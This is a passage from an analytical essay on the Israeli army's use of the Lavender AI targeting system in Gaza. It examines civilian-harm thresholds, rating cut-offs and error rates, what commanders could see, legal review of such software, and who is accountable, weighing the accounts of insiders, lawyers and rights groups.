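These officers also describe strikes that the army stopped or altered. In the IDF's *Behind the Eliminations of Senior Terror Leaders* (2026), another Major R., who commands a cell that specializes in killing enemy commanders, says his team cancelled an attack when the jets were already in the air, after noticing children playing on a soccer field. He also says planners made the strike on Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, more precise while the aircraft were on their way. The fighter pilot Col. A. told Eichner that aircrews can delay an attack, and that planners reject a proposed target if they are unsure of it.

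There is no good reason to doubt that these things happened. The officers describe their own work in detail, and Col. S. admits that some of his unit's strikes killed hostages. But most of their examples concern senior men, and Col. S. says that "the policy of July 2024 was not the policy of October 2023". By his count, the air force revised its thresholds for civilian harm more than 100 times during the war.

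### What the commander could see

No public account says that the commander who approved a strike saw Lavender's rating, the cut-off or the error rate. B. described a process in which the rating had no further use once a man passed the 20-second check. A commander would then have received a named target, a house and an estimate. This fits the *Washington Post*'s finding that intelligence reports did not show senior commanders which conclusions came from an algorithm. The IDF's web page says that the professionals who advise the commander receive intelligence and other information about the target, but doesn't specify what.

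Whoever approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists presumably knew about the sample check and the 10% error rate it found, but a mid-ranking officer deciding whether to strike one house may never have heard of it.

The missing information affects how a commander judges proportionality. In the invented example, only 51% of the people added by lowering the cut-off were militants. Suppose a commander sees one of their names with an estimate of five civilian deaths. He will weigh the death of a militant against five civilian deaths. He should weigh a roughly even chance of killing a militant against about five and a half expected civilian deaths, because the target himself may be a civilian. He cannot make that correction if somebody lowered the cut-off without telling him.

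The army told the *Times* that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender. To do so, a superior would need to see what the analyst had relied on, which a target file would not show if it only marked the man as confirmed without listing sources. Three officers said that their units treated a listing in Lavender as enough for confirmation. Their superiors either could not see this or did not object.

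The army knew how to present uncertainty to a commander. Nahalat Binyamin's planners routinely did so when the target was important enough.

### Four hours for one man

Planners had four hours to prepare the July 2024 attack on Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's armed wing. According to Ynet, they used that time to consider how the structures would collapse and how many displaced people in his compound would die. One of the project's officers, Lt. T., had up to ten teams preparing 20 targets for the next three hours. At that pace, each target gets at most 90 minutes of one team's time, and the teams can prepare 160 targets a day. In the first five weeks of the war, the air force was hitting well over twice that many a day. Other operations rooms shared the work, and an empty rocket launcher in a field needs little planning, but it is hard to see how every family home could have received this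 much attention.

The table sets what planners and the *Times*'s sources say about senior targets beside what insiders say about junior ones.

| | Senior commander | Junior operative, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Studied closely, though sometimes still imprecise | A phone near a home address, sometimes rechecked |
| Civilian estimate | Modelled for the particular building | Calculated automatically from the neighbourhood |
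| Weapon | Chosen for the structure or room | Unguided bomb on the whole house |
| Approval | As high as the chief of staff, and sometimes politicians | A mid-ranking officer, within the civilian limit |
| Check afterwards | Whether he died, and who died with him | Whether the building blew up |

Review by senior officials did not necessarily mean fewer deaths. The officials who could accept the most deaths also had the most time to consider a strike. On 17 October 2023 the air force destroyed several buildings in the Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's central Gaza brigade. A source told +972 Magazine that the army had authorized the deaths of about 300 civilians, even though it knew only roughly where Nofal was. A resident said the strike destroyed 16 to 18 houses. According to the *Times*, senior generals and sometimes political leaders approved the strikes that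 endangered more than 100 civilians.

The insiders disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior men lasted. E., one of the magazine's intelligence sources, said they took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. But the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and another source said the army added everyone on them to the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right about the whole army, the lightest checking began just as the mass bombing of junior men was ending, and did less harm than most accounts suggest. B. remembered that his side "took out thousands of people" through automated tracking, which is hard to fit into a week or two. E. may have been describing one unit. A list of strikes with their dates, targets and approving officers would settle the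 question.

### Saying no

Commanders did refuse strikes. B.'s unit called off attacks when its limit on civilian deaths fell to five, and C. mentioned attacks that did not go ahead. But C. added that officers did not care, because there was always another target. Refusing a strike could save one household without slowing the campaign.

Most of the known refusals and cancellations concern the people around the target. No source describes a commander rejecting a strike on a junior operative because he doubted that the man belonged to Hamas. This may be because most of the witnesses were analysts, who rarely learn why a strike did not happen, or because commanders had little reason to doubt a target whom intelligence had already confirmed.

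The mood also discouraged objections. B. said people around him were frustrated that they were not attacking enough. The National reports that a witness in *NAZA* described an atmosphere in which nobody objected and only completing the mission mattered. Even senior defence officials could be overruled. Ynet reports that Netanyahu ordered an attack on Hamas's leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar, against their recommendations, and Col. S.'s team had to turn the order into an airstrike, which failed.

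Maj. R. says the chief of staff told planners to keep a file on every strike, including their calculations, but he does not say when. If the instruction applied in October 2023, those files should show what each commander saw before approving a strike on a junior operative's home, and how often commanders refused.

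## Who has examined these decisions, and with what result?

Only someone with the power to open the strike files that Maj. R. describes could use them. Several Israeli and international bodies have that power or could seek it, but most of them examine one strike at a time, which can leave the thresholds unexamined. In the case of the warehouse guard at home with 18 relatives, under a civilian limit of 20, an investigator might find that the officer who approved the strike kept to the limit, or that 18 deaths were excessive even so and the officer was to blame. Neither finding would show who set the limit at 20, or on whose advice.

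### The army's own investigators

The Military Advocate General heads the corps that advises the army on its rules, and he also decides whether to open criminal investigations into soldiers. When a strike looks exceptional, a fact-finding mechanism under the General Staff collects the evidence and passes it to him. The army said in its October 2026 reply to *NAZA* that it had reviewed hundreds of incidents.

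A rating cut-off is not an incident, though, and the thresholds affect which strikes look exceptional. If planners expected 15 civilian deaths under a limit of 20, and 15 died, nothing went wrong by the army's standard. The insiders also say the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior men, so a strike that killed far more people than planned could have gone unnoticed.

In mid-2024 RUSI saw no indication that the army was trying to learn from its strikes, although the army could easily have verified deaths from journalists' reports, the health ministry and its own surveillance. The hundreds of reviews and Col. S.'s statement that the air force revised its limits more than 100 times weaken that criticism somewhat. But the air force was adjusting its own rules, and it published neither the new limits nor the reasons for them.

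An investigation of the civilian limit would also be awkward for the Military Advocate General. If the corps's lawyers approved the limit, as A. believed, the corps would be investigating its own advice. The difficulty is more institutional than personal, because Itai Ofir, the current Military Advocate General, did not hold the post in October 2023.

### Courts, parliament and the comptroller

In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity before an attack, and an independent investigation afterwards into whether the army had identified the right target. Those requirements are hard to reconcile with a 20-second check for a male voice and with moving on without knowing who had died. The army might answer that the judgment dealt with occasional strikes on individuals, not with a full-scale war.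 A petitioner could still ask the court to make the army produce the order that relaxed the check, if there was one.

The state comptroller can audit the army, and the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee can question its officers. Either could ask about a policy without waiting for a suspicious strike. The committee hears most evidence of this kind behind closed doors, so it could have questioned officers about Lavender without the public knowing.

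Outside researchers have had to work without the results of any private examination by these bodies. Human Rights Watch says its 2024 study drew on officials' public statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and material published by the army. It lists no finding by a court, a parliamentary committee or an auditor. When the organisation described the 20-second check in a June 2026 briefing, its source was +972 Magazine.

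### International courts and the United Nations

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, including superiors who fail to prevent crimes by people under their authority. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, mainly over starvation and the denial of aid. The judges said the prosecutor's material on attacks against civilians supported findings on only two incidents. That is little evidence about the rules that governed thousands of strikes. A case about the civilian limit would need the order of 7 October 2023 and proof of who approved it. The *New York Times* has reviewed orders from that month, so such documents evidently exist.

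The International Court of Justice judges states. Its July 2024 advisory opinion, which Human Rights Watch cites on discrimination against Palestinians, expressly excluded Israel's conduct in Gaza after the Hamas attack. South Africa's case against Israel, which began in December 2023, covers the war but alleges genocide, which requires intent to destroy a group. That intent is much harder to infer from a limit on civilian deaths than disregard for proportionality is.

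*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites a statement of 15 April 2024, twelve days after the Lavender article, in which UN experts deplored the use of "purported AI" to commit "domicide", the mass destruction of homes. The word "purported" suggests that the experts were working from reports and had not examined the software.

In June 2026 the UN convened talks in Geneva on military AI. The talks concern rules for every state and are not an inquiry into Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those talks, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and for states to disclose how they use such systems. Governments that are buying these tools will be hard to persuade to accept a moratorium. The briefing's examples include a British system meant to cut the targeting process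 from hours or days to minutes, and the American Maven system, which US forces reportedly used to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026.

### What the army published by mistake

The most concrete discovery by any outside body resulted from an error that exposed what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's public website on evacuations. Human Rights Watch found the data in May 2024. It covered the 620 sectors into which the army had divided Gaza, and gave each one's population figures, civilian movements, army presence and running total of attacks. The organisation mapped the data and found that it matched the army's positions in mid-November 2023. It could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the army had used it.

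The population figures were consistent with a census from ten years earlier. If planners did not update them before estimating how many people had fled, they would have missed a decade of growth. An officer could then keep to the civilian limit according to the estimate while the actual number of people in the building exceeded it.

Human Rights Watch reported the publication to Israel's Privacy Protection Authority, which deals with personal data. The files included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. The authority's remit does not cover whether a ten-year-old census was good enough for planning airstrikes.

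### Should lawyers have reviewed the software?

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), Mimran and Dahan defend the army's procedure but argue that armies should conduct a legal review of tools like Lavender and the Gospel before using them. Article 36 of the 1977 treaty requires such a review for any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Israel has not joined the treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 binds it as custom. Mimran and Dahan therefore also rely on the UN Human Rights Committee, which says that protecting the right to life calls for such an assessment.

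Their review has three stages. Lawyers first ask whether a treaty or custom bans the particular tool, and then whether its use might break a general prohibition. Last, they consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", an old formula for cases that no specific rule covers. Mimran and Dahan find no ban on military AI at the first stage. At the second, they conclude that the Gospel and Fire Factory, a program that assigns targets and calculates ammunition, don't directly break any prohibition because both systems only support decisions. They don't mention Lavender at that stage, and they don't say whether the army ever carried out such a review.

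A review would cover the thresholds only if it examined the program's settings as well as its software. In 2021, lawyers could reasonably have approved a program that proposed a couple of hundred names for analysts to study. The same program with a lower cut-off, a list of 37,000 names and almost no human checking would have needed a new legal opinion, even if nobody had changed the code.

Human Rights Watch sets a stricter standard, arguing that an army must establish how a system behaves before using it against real people. It adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another. By this standard, the insiders' check of several hundred names came late, because the army was already using Lavender as an aid, though the check was still better than approving the lists without a test.

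### Can a rating lawfully help to choose a target?

Some lawyers defend the systems and others condemn them, but nobody in this debate defends bombing a man because of his rating and a male voice. Schmitt's analysis for Articles of War calls the insiders' accounts "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value. Mimran and Dahan describe the 20-second check and the 10% error rate as alarming, if accurate. Human Rights Watch says that acting on the systems' output without enough scrutiny and harming civilians as a result would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes.

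They disagree about whether a well-run version would be lawful. Schmitt thinks it plainly would. He argues that analysts with more information than they can read will overlook things, and that a tool that gathers everything known about a man may turn up the report that clears him. Schmitt even considers it arguable that not using such systems could sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

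Human Rights Watch objects to the method itself, arguing that positive-unlabeled learning is inadequate for identifying lawful targets because the algorithm derives its criteria from data that are probably biased and incomplete, not from the law. Although the law presumes that a person is a civilian, using a rating system means starting to build a case against someone before anybody has a reason to suspect him.

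This objection is convincing when the rating determines whether someone is targeted, but it goes too far if it also rules out using a rating as a lead. Human analysts also begin with associations, such as a phone call to a known militant, and nobody thinks they must ignore these until they have proof. The presumption of civilian status governs whom an army may attack, and an analyst can apply it after looking at the rating. The organisation's 2026 briefing is easier to defend on this point, because its proposed moratorium applies to AI as the *basis* of a targeting decision.

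Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further. The introduction to their interview, *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, says their study shows that Lavender violates humanitarian law, and the German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), says they want such systems shut down immediately. *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026), a summary of a conference talk, says the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The insiders' testimony doesn't establish that goal. They describe officers who were hurried and largely indifferent to civilian deaths but who also gave up strikes when the limit fell to five, and an army whose goal was civilian harm would have had no reason to lower the limit.

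The defenders' case also has a weak point in its reliance on later checks. Schmitt considers the 20-second criticism somewhat out of context because other steps follow, and Mimran and Dahan say that the target room, with its lawyers and more senior intelligence officers, verifies the facts as well as the legality of an attack. This answers the criticism only if someone at a later step checked again whether the man was a militant, and the later steps the insiders remember dealt with the number of civilians in the building. Schmitt also points out that commanders often trust their own instincts over a machine. But a commander cannot be sceptical of a machine if, as the *Washington Post*'s sources said, his reports don't show that it was involved.

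Software may also play a part in the later steps. Mimran and Dahan place Lavender and the Gospel only in the intelligence phase, but they describe Fire Factory as combining target development with the choice of means to attack. Elliott considers this a warning sign. He argues that intelligence staff should find targets and operations staff should decide how to strike them, so that neither group bends the evidence to suit the other. Cox, the former military lawyer who replied to him, called such a separation misguided. He wrote that the two staffs work side by side in practice and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Cox is probably right about how armies work, but his reply makes it harder to present the later stages as an independent check on the first.

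Schmitt and Human Rights Watch also disagree about time pressure. Schmitt says that the tempo of a battle affects what counts as reasonable verification. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, but denies that an army can create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Israel did not choose the pressure of 7 October, with rockets in the air and hostages in Gaza, but it had much more control over the pace of bombing in the following weeks. Strikes on junior operatives asleep at home were rarely urgent. Elliott notes that no Israeli troops were on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so the main threat to them was rocket fire, and he finds it hard to believe that all of the first 3,600 targets were active launch sites.

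### Who answers for a cut-off?

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether responsibility falls on programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors, and write that existing legal frameworks are difficult to apply to such cases. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes existing humanitarian law as well equipped to deal with these systems. Both can be right, because the rules on what an army may attack apply whatever software it uses, but they were not written to divide the blame among a data scientist, an analyst and a commander who each did part of the work.

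Mimran and Dahan would not hold designers criminally liable, because the military commander makes the ultimate decision. This rule is reasonable when the commander understands what he is deciding, but a commander who orders a strike on a junior operative's home may never have seen the rating, the cut-off or the error rate. An honest mistake about who the target is will usually defeat a charge of deliberately attacking a civilian. If the insiders are right, whoever approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists knew the error rate, but that person ordered no particular strike. If liability depended only on the final decision, the person who knew most about the risk would therefore not be liable.

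The difference in knowledge is easy to quantify. If one marked man in ten is not a militant, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that *n* strikes include at least one such man is

1 − 0.9^*n*

At a 10% error rate, the chance that at least one target is not a militant is 10% for a single strike, 88% for 20 strikes and more than 99% for 50. An officer judging one case can believe that the target is among the nine in ten identified correctly, but whoever sets a rule for thousands of cases knows that it will kill people who are not militants.

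That knowledge is not enough for a conviction. Every commander in a large war knows that some strikes will hit the wrong people, and if that were a crime, no army could fight lawfully. The better argument against the person who set the rule is that the rule removed a check the army had time to make. The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on attacks. A prosecutor could argue that setting a cut-off for all later attacks, and telling officers to accept anyone above it, amounted to planning those attacks. The defence would reply that the cut-off only selected names for analysts to investigate. The legal question therefore depends on whether the analysts still had to investigate, which is disputed.

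Even if the prosecutor won that point, a failure to take precautions is more clearly a breach by the state than a crime by an individual. A superior may also be liable for tolerating violations by subordinates, which would matter if the requirement to check each man stayed in force and officers in the target rooms ignored it dozens of times a day.

Human Rights Watch assigns ultimate responsibility more widely, to the owners, developers and users of these systems. That would include those who chose the cut-off. But the organisation does not distinguish moral responsibility from criminal guilt, and developers who warned against lowering a cut-off would have a good defence to a criminal charge. In its 2026 briefing, it instead describes an "accountability gap" that makes it harder for victims to obtain a remedy.

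Schmitt, who is the most favourable of these writers to the systems, points out that a state is responsible for its soldiers' conduct even when they exceed their orders. Israel's responsibility is therefore the same whether a general relaxed the review or analysts abandoned it without permission, although the general's own responsibility depends greatly on which of these happened.

### The inquiries into the film

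The official inquiries that *NAZA* prompted were about the film. On 14 September 2026, four days after the premiere, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered the army to set up a team under the head of its Planning Directorate to find ways of countering the allegations. *IDF chief orders legal review, classified leak probe over NAZA film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Zamir also told Ofir to examine legal action against those involved, possibly including the soldiers who gave interviews. Another inquiry was to look into the disclosure of classified material. As reported, these orders did not include examining who had set a rating cut-off or a civilian limit.

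Zamir issued them after consulting the heads of several offices that an inquiry into the thresholds would need to question. They included Ofir, the commander of Unit 8200 and the air force commander, Omer Tishler. As the air force's chief of staff in October 2023, Tishler had told reporters that it was striking whole neighbourhoods. Zamir called the film a set of "blood libels", a judgement he based on "what has been published thus far". The same day the army's spokesman, Effie Defrin, rejected the allegations as "false and distorted" and asked for a full screening, i24NEWS reported in *IDF Spokesperson rejects allegations in 'NAZA' film, calls for full screening* (2026).

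Accounts of the next two days conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Chief peruses investigation into 'NAZA' film, seeks Shin Bet support* says Zamir instructed Ofir to open an investigation on 15 September, and the army asked the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, to help. Columbia Journalism Review, citing Haaretz, says the Shin Bet approached the army to ask whether it had begun an investigation. The army answered that it had not, and had not decided whether to, because its officials had not seen the film. The Jerusalem Post article partly supports this account, saying the army would send the Shin Bet a formal request only after Ofir had reached a decision with the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara. Zamir had probably ordered Ofir to consider an investigation, which some reports treated as the start of one.

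Politicians responded more harshly. The culture minister, Miki Zohar, accused Abraham and Szor of treason. Netanyahu said he planned laws that would raise the damages for defamation twentyfold and revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames Israeli soldiers, according to Columbia Journalism Review. *The Campaign Against NAZA* (The Seventh Eye, 2026) reported on 22 September that dozens of journalists had signed a petition against the incitement. Truth can be a defence to defamation in Israel if the publication served the public interest, so a lawsuit might bring the orders of October 2023 before a judge. But a twentyfold increase in damages would also discourage people from publishing such claims.

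The head of Southern Command, Yaniv Asor, was milder, promising that "when a failure is revealed, we will examine, learn, and correct". The leak inquiry could produce some of the evidence for such an examination. If investigators identify the witnesses, the army will learn which posts they held, and therefore whether any saw the final stages of targeting. It could also ask those who worked with Lavender's lists who gave them the cut-off. But witnesses who face prosecution have good reason to say nothing more. A prosecution would also be awkward for the army, which has called the film a libel but would have to tell a court which parts of the testimony were genuine secrets.
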